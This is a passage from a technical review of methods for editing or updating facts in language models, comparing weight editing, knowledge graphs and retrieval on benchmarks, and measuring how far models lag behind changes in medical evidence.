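OneEdit also writes reversed facts. When Ivana Trump's husband changes from Donald Trump to someone else, the graph should no longer list her as Donald Trump's wife. Finally, the system takes eight related triples from the graph and writes them into the model with each edit. These are the results for Qwen2-7B, using MEMIT to make the edits:

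| Test | Method | Reliability | Locality | Reversed fact | One further link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits | MEMIT | 97.2% | 98.6% | 66.5% | 40.2% |
| Single edits | OneEdit | 95.5% | 95.6% | 92.3% | 76.3% |
| Same fact edited three times | MEMIT | 99.9% | 99.8% | 54.4% | 38.0% |
| Same fact edited three times | OneEdit | 85.2% | 99.4% | 85.9% | 71.6% |

The single edits concern American politicians. OneEdit's higher scores in the last two columns come partly from writing the tested consequences directly into the model. This is legitimate, but it works only for consequences in the graph. OneEdit was also less reliable than MEMIT when several users changed the same fact. Zhang and colleagues say that gaps in the graph and mistakes in turning requests into triples limit the system.

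The researchers call OneEdit a prototype. They tested it by editing in false facts, using graphs grown from about 500 Wikidata entities, which they checked themselves. ChainEdit (2025), a newer system, also edits groups of logically connected facts, but it too depends on rules taken from a graph.

### InfuserKI: teaching only the missing facts

A graph can also show which facts a model lacks. In *InfuserKI*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) turned triples from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies, into multiple-choice questions for LLaMA-2-7B. If the model answered wrongly, they treated the fact as unknown and trained the model on it.

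The original weights stay fixed. InfuserKI places a small trainable network, called an adapter, beside the feed-forward layer in 30 of the model's 32 layers. Another small network, the gate, reads the feed-forward layer's input and produces a number r between 0 and 1. The output becomes

FF(x) + r · A(x)

where A(x) comes from the adapter. The researchers train the gate on a balanced mix of known and unknown facts, so that r is high when the model lacks the answer and low when it has it. If r is zero, the layer's output is the same as the original layer would give for that input. With 2,500 triples, the results were:

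| Method | New facts learned | Known facts kept | Score on new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 92% | 80% | 77% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a compressed model) | 97% | 88% | 75% |
| InfuserKI without the gate | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| InfuserKI | 99% | 99% | 88% |

The gate accounts for 7 points of the improvement in keeping known facts. With 25,000 triples, InfuserKI still kept 99% of known facts, compared with 90% for LoRA. This update is much larger than those in most editing studies, but the known facts came from the same medical graph, so the result is little evidence that the model kept other knowledge or skills.

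Wang and colleagues aimed to add missing facts, and correcting outdated ones may be harder. The gate uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the model can already answer correctly. Outdated advice that was correct when the model learned it may look the same as current knowledge, and the gate would then block the correction.

### KEDKG: keeping the edits in the graph

In *Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and store the edits in a graph. Their system, KEDKG, extracts triples from each new statement and links the names to Wikidata entries, so that "U.S." and "United States" count as one entity. KEDKG deletes any existing triple that has the same subject and relation as a new one.

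To answer a question that needs several facts, a fine-tuned language model first splits it into simpler questions. For each one, two small classifiers look for a matching entity and relation in the graph. KEDKG uses the stored object if the relation's estimated probability of being relevant is above 50%, and otherwise asks the language model. In one example, the edits state that association football comes from Brazil and that Brazil is in Africa. KEDKG then works out which continent Watford F.C.'s sport comes from:

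| Simpler question | Where the answer comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Watford F.C. play? | Language model | Association football |
| Which country did it come from? | Graph | Brazil |
| Which continent is Brazil in? | Graph | Africa |

Lu and colleagues tested KEDKG on the 3,000 MQuAKE chains with false edits, using Llama 2 7B. An answer counted only if every step was right:

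| Method | Batch of 1 | Batch of 100 | All edits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 6.4% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| PokeMQA, which also stores edits outside the model | 30.6% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| KEDKG | 63.7% | 55.4% | 43.9% |

With all the edits loaded, deleting conflicting triples raised the share of correct final answers from 41.1% to 48.3%. Deleting them made almost no difference with a batch of one, where conflicts are rare. KEDKG always keeps the newest triple, which is sensible when the world has changed, but an incorrect edit that arrives later will replace a correct fact.

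On real changes to Wikidata, KEDKG's lead was smaller. With all edits loaded, it got every step right 66.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for PokeMQA, but PokeMQA gave the correct final answer slightly more often (74.4% against 71.2%). The other models tested, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, are also old.

### Can the model still work out the old fact?

Researchers also use graphs to test edits. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) looked for old facts that a model could still deduce after an edit. They used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. The edit was a complete success by the usual measure, but 80 of 100 chains of questions still led to Hogwarts. For example, the model might still place Harry in Gryffindor, and Gryffindor at Hogwarts.

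To find such chains, ThinkEval asks a model to reason step by step, extracts triples from its answers, and joins them into a graph. People then remove errors and add missing links. The test asks one simple question per link and calculates a score called indirect fact recovery (IFR):

IFR = [Σᵢ (R′ᵢ / Rᵢ) / √nᵢ] / [Σᵢ 1/√nᵢ]

Rᵢ is the product of the probabilities of the original answers along chain i before the edit, R′ᵢ is the same product after the edit, and nᵢ is the number of steps in the chain. Shorter chains get more weight. Suppose there are two chains, both with R = 1. If R′ is 0.2 for the direct question and 0.8 for a two-step chain, the IFR is (0.2 + 0.8/√2) / (1 + 1/√2), or about 0.45.

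A lower IFR is better, provided that the edit leaves other facts intact. A second score, preservation, measures how far the original answers about related facts survive. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were:

| Method | Edit success | IFR | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 95.8% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MEMIT | 79.2% | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| RECT | 70.8% | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| ROME | 83.3% | 0.13 | 0.69 |

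ROME's low IFR is probably a sign of damage, because a chain of facts also breaks if the model forgets a true fact it should keep, such as Gryffindor being at Hogwarts. None of the methods removed the old fact while leaving the surrounding facts intact.

Only 24 of the benchmark's 1,406 chains have one step, which suggests that the benchmark covers only about 24 edited facts. Even so, the problem could matter in medicine, where a model with corrected advice on aspirin might infer the old advice from supporting facts that the edit did not change.

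### Larger tests built from graphs

*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from Wikidata, with 311,000 entries in 25 fields. For each edit, a program follows links in the graph to find longer chains. The answer to a question about a chain should reflect the edit if the chain contains the whole edited triple, and stay the same if it contains only part of the triple or none of it. For example, one edit gives Nevada as the place where the Alkali meteorite was found, and a related question is about the lowest temperature ever recorded in the place where the meteorite was found.

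Generality in this benchmark includes consequences like that one as well as rewordings. On Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.7% | 51.8% | 100% |
| ROME | 75.8% | 51.4% | 95.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 69.0% | 93.5% |
| SERAC | 99.0% | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| IKE (new fact and examples in the prompt) | 93.5% | 89.5% | 80.8% |

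ROME was no better at these questions than the unedited model, so GLAME's small gains over ROME on older models are weak evidence that it would work well on newer ones. SERAC and IKE did best on generality but changed more answers that should have stayed the same. Generality tended to be lower in the social and applied sciences than in the natural sciences and humanities.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, tested a wider range of models, 13 with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to write graphs for biology, economics, history and physics, with broad concepts at the top and specific examples at the bottom. They compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, a method for making models forget, using up to 10,000 training examples.

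The consistency test used questions about each fact in both directions, such as what Paris is the capital of and what the capital of France is. As the number of training examples grew, accuracy on the direct questions stopped improving or fell, while the model still answered the reversed questions from its old knowledge, so it could contradict itself depending on how a user phrased the question. In open-ended answers, the reported rate of such contradictions was 30% for editing and 12% for unlearning. Editing also more often changed related facts that should have stayed the same (35% against 15%), but unlearning left more of the old knowledge in place. History was the hardest subject to update.

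The paper is inconsistent about whether unwanted changes are worse near the top or the bottom of the graph, so it gives little guidance on which facts are safer to edit. Its answer key also comes from GPT-4o's graph. The researchers checked the questions against that graph and inspected some by hand, but an answer based on a false triple could still be counted as correct.

### When the graph is wrong

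The papers on these seven systems do not give an error rate for Wikidata or UMLS. Chen and colleagues kept only 29.9 million of Wikidata's 113.7 million entities, but they removed the others for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as having no English name. To estimate the error rate, researchers would need to check a random sample of triples against outside sources, preferably with separate figures for each relation. Even if only 1% of the half a million changes that Thede and colleagues collected were false, a developer who wrote them all into a model would make about 5,000 erroneous edits.

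Other triples are true only for a while. Lu and colleagues illustrate repeated edits with the host of the next Olympic Games, which changes from Tokyo to Paris and then to Los Angeles. Each answer expires when the Games end. For the change from Paris to Los Angeles, the question also needs to specify the Summer Games, because the Winter Games in Milan and Cortina came in between. Wikidata's editors can attach dates and other qualifiers to a triple, but a program that copies only the subject, relation and object will lose them. Including the date in the question, as in "Who was president of the United States in 2022?", gives the model a fact that won't expire.

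Relations with several correct objects cause a different error. OneEdit and KEDKG treat a second object as a replacement for the first. If the graph links hypertension to kidney disease and an editor adds a link to stroke, either system would delete the link to kidney disease. Developers could avoid this by marking which relations allow only one object and checking for conflicts only in those.

Mistakes can also arise when a program turns triples into sentences. An example in the InfuserKI paper is (Sutura cranii, has finding site, Acrocephalosyndactyly type 5). Sutura cranii is a joint in the skull, and Acrocephalosyndactyly type 5 is a syndrome in which such joints close too early. The finding site of a disorder is a part of the body, so the triple appears backwards. In the resulting training sentence, "the finding site for Sutura cranii is associated with" the syndrome. A model could learn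 that sentence, pass every test made from the same triple, and still have the relation backwards.

### What a conflict check can detect

A program can compare a new triple with the ones already in the graph, but a conflict doesn't show which of them is false. Suppose the family graph still lists Ruth as Tom's mother, although his mother is really Helen, and has no birthplace for him. A check that allows one object per relation would give these results:

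| New triple | True? | Already in the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Tom, mother, Helen) | Yes | (Tom, mother, Ruth) | Conflict |
| (Tom, mother, Lucy) | No | (Tom, mother, Ruth) | Conflict |
| (Tom, birthplace, Hull) | No | Nothing | No conflict |
| (hypertension, associated with, stroke) | Yes | (hypertension, associated with, kidney disease) | Conflict |

More rules would help in some cases. If the graph recorded that Lucy was younger than Tom, a program could reject her as his mother. But no rule would catch the false birthplace if it was consistent with everything else in the graph.

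The hasty aspirin triple from earlier would also get through. "Not recommended" conflicts with the old "recommended", so OneEdit or KEDKG would delete the old triple and accept the new one, leaving the graph consistent but wrong. To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare the new triple with the task force's actual recommendation before the update.

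## Is it better to keep new facts outside the weights?

A developer can store new facts outside a model's weights. This avoids training that could make the model forget, but the system has to find the right fact for each question, and the model has to use it. When researchers tried this with half a million changes to Wikidata, a simple lookup beat both weight editing and fine-tuning on direct questions but barely helped with questions that combined two facts.

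### Putting the fact in the prompt

The simplest approach is to write the new fact above the question in the prompt. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J with false facts from CounterFact and found that the model applied them too widely. Locality was 83.2% when the prompt contained no new fact and 37.9% when it did.

Their method, in-context knowledge editing (IKE), adds 32 worked examples to the prompt. Each example states a new fact, asks a question and gives the right answer. There are three kinds:

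- Copy examples ask for the new fact directly.
- Update examples ask for it in other words.
- Retain examples ask about something else and give the original answer.

A program picks the examples most similar to the edit and puts the closest ones last. These are the results on GPT-J, with ROME for comparison:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% |
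| New fact alone | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| IKE | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| IKE without retain examples | 100% | 99.8% | 11.5% |
| IKE without update examples | 100% | 73.8% | 83.4% |
| IKE with randomly chosen examples | 100% | 95.8% | 45.0% |

Without retain examples, the model used the new answer almost everywhere, so it mainly learns from the examples when to leave an answer unchanged. IKE also worked better on larger models, reaching 98.8% generalization and 85.1% locality on OPT-175B (175 billion parameters). These figures use CounterFact's lenient scoring, and Zheng and colleagues note that their facts and questions all had the same format, while real ones would vary.

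The main drawback is a longer prompt, because every question must be accompanied by the examples. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) aims to replace them with a much shorter prompt that has the same effect. *DistillMIKE* instead trains a LoRA adapter so that the model no longer needs the examples. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reliability, generalization and locality as competing goals when building the prompt.

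Thede and colleagues made question-answer pairs from Wikidata that total 6.9 million tokens. That is far too many to send with each question, so a system has to choose a smaller set that still contains the right fact.

### Deciding when an edit applies

SERAC makes that choice with a trained classifier. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, keep the edits in a list. When a question x arrives, the classifier estimates, for each edit, the probability that the question falls within its scope. If z is the edit with the highest probability, β, the system's answer is

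h(z, x) if β ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

Here f is the original model, and h is a second, usually smaller model trained to answer as if the edit were true. Adding an edit only lengthens the list of stored edits, so adding edits one by one gives the same result as adding them all at once. With 75 edits, SERAC did almost as well as with one, while MEND failed almost completely.

Most of SERAC's errors come from the classifier. On a set of difficult questions, it recognized 98.5% of simple rewordings but only 85.5% of questions that required some reasoning from the edit. The second model answered 98.7% of those harder questions correctly when it had the right edit. If the two kinds of error are independent, the whole system would answer about 84% of the harder questions correctly (0.855 × 0.987).

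The classifier can also apply an edit where it doesn't belong. In a fact-checking test, it did so for 29% of claims that were closely related to an edit but outside its scope. Many of these claims involved numbers, and Mitchell and colleagues note that a classifier may have difficulty distinguishing a report of 105,000 deaths from one of 111,000. The advice on aspirin changes at the age of 60, so the same weakness could lead a model to give a 58-year-old the advice for a 62-year-old.

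The second model is another weak point. In the main question-answering tests, it was T5-small, which is much smaller than the model it stood in for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *WISE* that such a model cannot generalize as well as the original. SERAC also uses only one edit per answer, so it cannot combine two.

### Storing edits as activations

GRACE stores numbers taken from inside the model instead of text. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key k, which is the vector that reached the layer when the model made the original mistake, and a value v, which gradient descent adjusts until it leads to the right answer. The entry also has a radius ε. If a new question produces a vector h, and k is the nearest key, the layer's output is

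v if |h − k| < ε, and the usual output otherwise

In GPT-type models, the replacement happens only at the last token of the prompt.

The program adjusts the radii as edits arrive. Suppose a new edit with a starting radius of 3 is at a distance of 4 from an existing entry whose radius is also 3. The two regions would overlap, since 4 is less than 3 + 3. If both have the same answer, the program widens the existing radius to 6, which covers the new edit too. If the answers differ, it adds a new entry and gives both entries a radius of 2, half the distance between them.

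In a test on a very small question-answering model, 1,000 edits needed only 137 entries because many edits shared an answer. The codebook made the model 1.32 times slower, regardless of how many entries it held. A developer can inspect the codebook and delete an entry without changing the weights, but deleting an entry that covers several edits would undo all of them.

The radius also limits GRACE, because rewording a question often produces a vector outside it, and the model then gives its old answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, GRACE's generalization was 36% after one edit and 8% after 1,000. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, increased the radius from 1 to 15 and found little improvement. They concluded that the vector for a single token doesn't capture enough of a question's meaning.

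Even when an entry matches, it changes only one answer. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, but the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

### Editing a copy of the weights

WISE tries to combine the flexibility of weights with the safety of separate storage. Wang and colleagues copy the value matrix W of one feed-forward layer and fine-tune only the copy, W′. A router then decides which matrix to use for each input. If k is the list of match strengths in that layer, the router calculates

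Δ = |(W′ − W)k|

which measures how far the copy's output differs from the original's. The threshold is the smallest Δ produced by any edit so far. Inputs above it go to the copy, and all others go to the original matrix. During training, an extra loss term raises Δ for edits and lowers it for unrelated text.

Suppose three edits produce values of 12, 15 and 9. The threshold is then 9, and an unrelated question with a value of 7 goes to the original matrix, as it should. If a fourth edit produces a value of 6, the threshold drops to 6 and the same question now goes to the copy. A single weak edit can therefore make the router less accurate for all questions.

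To reduce interference, WISE divides the edits into groups and trains each group on a random selection of the copy's weights. With two groups that each use 20% of the weights, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) belong to both. WISE then merges the groups into one copy. Edits in the same group still share weights, so they can overwrite each other as they would in the original matrix.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on ZsRE questions:

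| Method | Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1 | 99% | 36% | 100% |
| GRACE | 1,000 | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| WISE | 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| WISE | 1,000 | 77% | 72% | 100% |

Without the extra loss term, WISE's locality after 1,000 edits fell to 72%, so the router does protect unrelated answers. But it sends some questions about edits to the wrong place. In a version with several copies, the average of the three scores after 3,000 edits was 73%, and it would have been 82% if the router had always chosen correctly. He et al. tested this version and found that only about 30% of tokens went to the right matrix.

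The scores in the table are probably too high because, according to He and colleagues, the WISE team used teacher forcing. On the realistic version of QAEdit, WISE did far worse.

### Letting the model choose the fact

Selective contextual reasoning (SCR), the method that He and colleagues propose, goes back to storing plain text. It answers a question in three steps:

1. A retriever compares the question with every stored statement and picks the most similar ones.
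2. The language model reads these and either chooses the one that answers the question or replies that none does.
3. If it chose one, the model answers with that statement in the prompt. Otherwise it answers the question on its own.

The second step is necessary because similarity is a poor guide to relevance. If the store contains a false statement that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, a question about his mother looks very similar to it, but a language model can usually recognize that the statement is irrelevant to the question.

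He and colleagues compared SCR with ten editing methods, using normal generation without teacher forcing. An answer counted as correct if the expected words appeared within the first 30 tokens. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B after 839 false facts about popular Wikidata entities:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 58.5% | 42.4% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
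| WISE | 1.9% | 2.4% | 88.7% | 6.4% |
| GRACE | 95.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |
| SCR | 92.4% | 83.6% | 98.0% | 35.3% |

(GRACE's reliability is far higher here than on QAEdit, probably because this test repeated the edit prompt exactly, while QAEdit added an instruction.)

SCR was the only method with high scores on the first three measures, and it beat the methods that edit weights in the later comparison by Ren and colleagues. Still, it got about two-thirds of the portability questions wrong and, like SERAC, it passes on only one stored fact at a time.

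SCR also failed to answer some direct questions correctly when the answers were in its store. Its reliability was 79% on ZsRE with Llama 3.1 and only 52% on the popular entities with Llama 2. The retriever may have missed the statement, or the model may have rejected or ignored it. These overall scores don't distinguish between the three causes.

LightEdit, a newer system, also selects relevant edits and leaves the weights unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) reports that LightEdit's locality stayed above 99% on every dataset in tests with GPT-J, and that its reliability on ZsRE held steady as edits accumulated. GPT-J dates from 2021, so those results give little indication of how well LightEdit would work with a current model.

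### Half a million changes to Wikidata

Most of these tests used about a thousand edits, which usually inserted false facts. WikiBigEdit, the benchmark that Thede and colleagues built from Wikidata, has 506,035 questions about real changes, split into eight batches of 26,790 to 121,754. The researchers tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and xGen. Before any update, the models failed on about 82% of the questions.

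Llama 2 7B collapsed within the first few hundred updates when edited with ROME, MEMIT or a revised version of ROME. WISE avoided a collapse and learned some new facts, but its accuracy then declined steadily. Within 10,000 updates, accuracy had returned to the unedited model's level, which means WISE protected the old knowledge but did not retain the new facts.

Thede and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning with a small LoRA adapter of rank 4, making ten passes through each batch. This worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates. Accuracy then kept falling until it was at or below its original level, especially on unrelated questions and those that combined two facts. Adapters with a higher rank were unstable and failed completely on Mistral.

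Merging made LoRA more durable. After each batch, the program averages the adapter's weights with their earlier values, using a weight of 0.25. If the 0.25 applies to the newer values, a number that was 0.40 before a batch and 0.80 after it becomes

0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50

The adapter therefore moves only a quarter of the way towards each new batch. It learns less at first, and merging overtook plain LoRA only after about 100,000 updates, or roughly seven weeks of the Wikidata changes in this collection. It remained better from then on, and training on new facts sometimes improved recall of earlier ones. This fits the evidence from AlphaEdit that smaller changes to the weights let a model withstand more edits.

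The comparison favours LoRA in one respect, because LoRA trained on tens of thousands of facts together, so that they acted as replay for each other, while ROME wrote its facts in sequence. The study also predates FisherEdit and GLIME and did not test AlphaEdit, so its results are stronger evidence against the older weight editors than against the newest ones.

### What retrieval achieved

For retrieval, Thede and colleagues stored every question-answer pair along with a vector that represents the meaning of the question. At test time, a program found the two stored questions closest to the new one and put them in the prompt with their answers. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was as follows:

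| Question | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|
| Same wording as the stored question | Nearly 100% |
| Reworded | 78.6% |
| Rewritten in the voice of a character, such as a pirate or detective | 66.2% |
| Combining two stored facts | Little better than before the update |

On the original questions, retrieval was nearly three times as accurate as the editing methods. It also did better than LoRA with merging on all the usual measures. But answering took up to twice as long once the store held all the facts. LoRA doesn't add this delay, so it may suit a developer who needs fast answers and can accept more mistakes.

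The near-perfect score is little evidence of how well a model would do in use, because the system only had to find a question identical to the one it was given. The reworded questions are a fairer test, but they are still easier than many real ones, because a program had checked that each contained the subject and relation of the stored fact. A doctor might ask what a healthy 65-year-old should take to prevent a heart attack, without mentioning aspirin or the task force, and the retriever would have less to match.

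Weight editing has a similar problem. ROME ties its edit to the key for "aspirin", so a question that never uses the word may not trigger the edit. This problem is therefore a reason to doubt the high scores for retrieval, but not to prefer weight editing.

### Why two-step questions fail

A question that combines two facts usually leaves out the entity that links them. For example, "Who makes the product that gave the podcast its name?" doesn't mention the iPod, so it shares few words with "Apple makes the iPod."

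Thede and colleagues found that retrieval supplied the first fact less than half the time, the second even less often, and both for only 10% of questions. Even a model that always combined the two correctly could have gained at most 10 percentage points from those questions. The actual gain was smaller because the models did about as well with both facts as with just the first.

The retrieval failure is easier to fix. A system can look up the first fact, find the name "iPod" in it, and search again. KEDKG does roughly this when it splits a question into simpler ones. Newer models may also have less difficulty combining facts. Qwen3-4B could usually apply and combine facts that O'Neill and colleagues put in its prompt, though their test used only twenty facts and supplied the right ones.

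### What happens as the store grows

Retrieval showed no forgetting on questions in their original wording, no matter how many facts the store held. On reworded questions, accuracy for older batches fell each time a large new batch was added. The older entries were unchanged, but the retriever had more similar entries to confuse them with. This looks the same as forgetting to a user, but it is easier for a developer to fix because a better retriever could find the old entries again.

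Storing edits as text takes little disk space. SERAC's edits take about 3 kilobytes each, so half a million would need about 1.5 gigabytes, much less than the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. GRACE would need far more space. In a model whose layers pass on vectors of 4,096 numbers, each GRACE entry has 8,193 numbers (a key, a value and a radius). If every WikiBigEdit fact needed its own entry, the codebook would hold about 4.1 billion numbers, more than half as many as the 7-billion-parameter model has.

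Mitchell and colleagues suggest emptying SERAC's list from time to time by training a copy of the original model to imitate the whole system. But that would put the facts back into the weights, and distillation preserved few of the earlier facts in the tests by O'Neill and colleagues.

Another option is to delete old entries. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, store events in a graph with their dates and remove those that are too old or have few links. A frozen Llama 3 8B then answers questions using events retrieved from the graph. They report about 7% less forgetting than with fine-tuning and 5% better accuracy on the order of events than with ordinary retrieval. These gains are small, and the deletion rule would be risky for medical facts. An old recommendation may still be current, and facts about rare diseases tend to have few links. It would be safer to delete an entry only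 when the organization that issued the advice replaces or withdraws it.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A model may have the correct fact in its prompt and still answer from its weights. Mitchell and colleagues measured this by keeping SERAC's classifier but giving the retrieved edit to the original model instead of the specially trained one. Success fell from 98.6% to 48.7% on ordinary questions and from 91.3% to 27.8% on harder ones. The original model, T5-large, had been trained to answer questions from memory, so it had little practice reading supplied facts.

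Later models seem to follow the prompt more readily. With the same store of facts about popular entities, SCR's reliability was 52% on Llama 2, 92% on Llama 3.1 and 89% on Mistral. But the language model also helps choose the fact, so some of this difference may come from better selection. Nearly all of these tests use false facts, which it is reasonable for a model to reject. Models may accept true corrections more readily, although a model trained on many repetitions of the old advice could still give it.

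Zheng and colleagues found that the old answer kept at least half of its original probability in about 50% of cases with IKE, compared with under 1% with ROME. They consider this an advantage of IKE, because adding a newer fact should not erase one tied to an earlier date. A model updated with the current president should still be able to name the president in 2017, and a doctor reading an old patient record might need to know the 2016 advice on aspirin. However, the old answer can return whenever the system fails to retrieve the new one.

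### Storing a whole recommendation

Facts stored outside the weights can be written as ordinary text instead of triples. SERAC accepts edits written as ordinary statements, and SCR retrieves text. A developer could store the 2022 aspirin advice as one paragraph, with the age bands, the 10% threshold and the warning about bleeding. The model would then read all the conditions together, without having to recombine five separately learned facts. A doctor could check the paragraph behind an answer, and the developer could replace it when the task force changed its advice.

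Many commercial assistants already work similarly, searching the web and reading whole pages before answering. But the experiments described here mostly used short facts with one correct answer, and none tested whether a model applies every condition in a retrieved recommendation. For example, a system could find the right paragraph for a 58-year-old patient and still overlook their history of stomach ulcers.

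## How far do models lag behind changes in medical knowledge?

Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical research, often reviews a question again when new trials appear. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once by January 2024. The verdict had changed for 512 of them, or a third. A model trained on older text may still give the earlier verdict.

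### How medical knowledge changes

New trials can settle an open question. In 2011, Cochrane's reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, they had enough evidence to conclude that the drugs may help a little but also increase bacterial resistance.

Organizations also revise their guidelines. In March 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) lowered the viral load at which it recommends treatment for people with chronic hepatitis B and elevated liver enzymes from 20,000 to 2,000 units per millilitre of blood. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented patient with 3,000 units, who qualifies for treatment on these grounds under the new guideline but not under the old one.

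A manufacturer or regulator can withdraw a drug, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A journal can retract a study because of errors or fraud. Nobody should rely on a retracted study, but its conclusion may still be true.

### Wrong, out of date or disputed

An old statement may have been wrong all along, or right until a certain date. Two current guidelines can also disagree. A knowledge graph should handle each case differently:

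| Case | Example | Correction to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong all along | Intensive glucose control saves critically ill patients | Replace the triple |
| Right until a certain date | WHO's hepatitis B threshold is 20,000 units | Give the triple an end date and add the new one |
| Disputed | Routine mammograms should start at 40, or at about 50 | Keep both triples and name the organization behind each |

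Doctors thought intensive glucose control helped critically ill patients until a large trial found in 2009 that it increased deaths. The hepatitis threshold, like the 2016 advice on aspirin, was correct as official advice until the issuing organization changed it. In 2024, the US task force recommended mammograms from the age of 40, while England's health service first invited women at about 50. The conflict checks in OneEdit and KEDKG would delete the older triple in all three cases.

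### Questions whose answers changed

Vladika and colleagues built two datasets from the summaries of Cochrane reviews. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information). The full dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. MedChangeQA contains the 512 questions whose verdict changed, each with its latest verdict and the most recent outdated one. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 and corrected any errors. They also judged 92% of the verdicts correct in a sample of 100 from the full dataset.

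Eight models answered from memory. Their F1 scores combine precision (how many of the answers "supported", for example, were right) with recall (how many of the supported questions got that answer), averaged over the three verdicts. These are the results on MedChangeQA:

| Model | F1 against outdated verdicts | F1 against latest verdicts | Answers matching the outdated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
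| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge. Six of the eight scored higher against the outdated verdicts, but mostly by three points or less. A model that picked verdicts at random would get an F1 of about 33 in either column and match the outdated verdict a third of the time, so the scores don't show whether a model remembers the old verdict or knows neither. The models did somewhat better on the full dataset, with F1 scores of 36.5 to 45.7.

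The models' written explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge. Vladika and colleagues read a large number of them and found that the models often cited reviews many years old. Average scores on the full dataset were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' training data ran to about 2023, so a cutoff date can't explain a decline that began years earlier. In OLMo 2's public training text, the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones. Older findings have had longer to spread across the web, which probably makes them easier for a model to learn.

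### Advice altered by hand

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can reject bad advice. They took 195 current recommendations on diabetes and on HIV and related infections, and wrote a contradictory version of each. Some versions changed a number, such as a blood glucose threshold. Others changed the treatment, the intended patients, how care was organized, or the strength of the advice.

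A language model then turned each version into 11 patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290. Ten of the 11 included a complication, such as a patient's self-diagnosis or social circumstances. The seven models tested had to endorse the current advice and reject the altered advice.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. GPT-4o had the highest average of these two rates, at 65%, while a model that endorsed everything would average 50%. Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the altered advice, but its average was no higher than 60%, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice.

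The altered recommendations had never been official guidance, so a model that endorsed one was not necessarily relying on outdated knowledge. It may tend to agree with plausible advice. Wu and colleagues first named the benchmark DriftMedQA and called these recommendations outdated. In the published version, they renamed it ConflictMedQA and called the recommendations incorrect, which is more accurate.

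They also tried two remedies. For retrieval, they stored the 195 current recommendations and put the two most similar to each scenario in the prompt. The other remedy was direct preference optimization, which, like GLIME's preference training, uses pairs of better and worse answers. They measured how often a model endorsed both versions of a recommendation, among the pairs where it endorsed at least one:

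| Remedy | Llama-3-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Retrieval | 70% | 40% |
| Retrieval and preference training | 26% | 10% |

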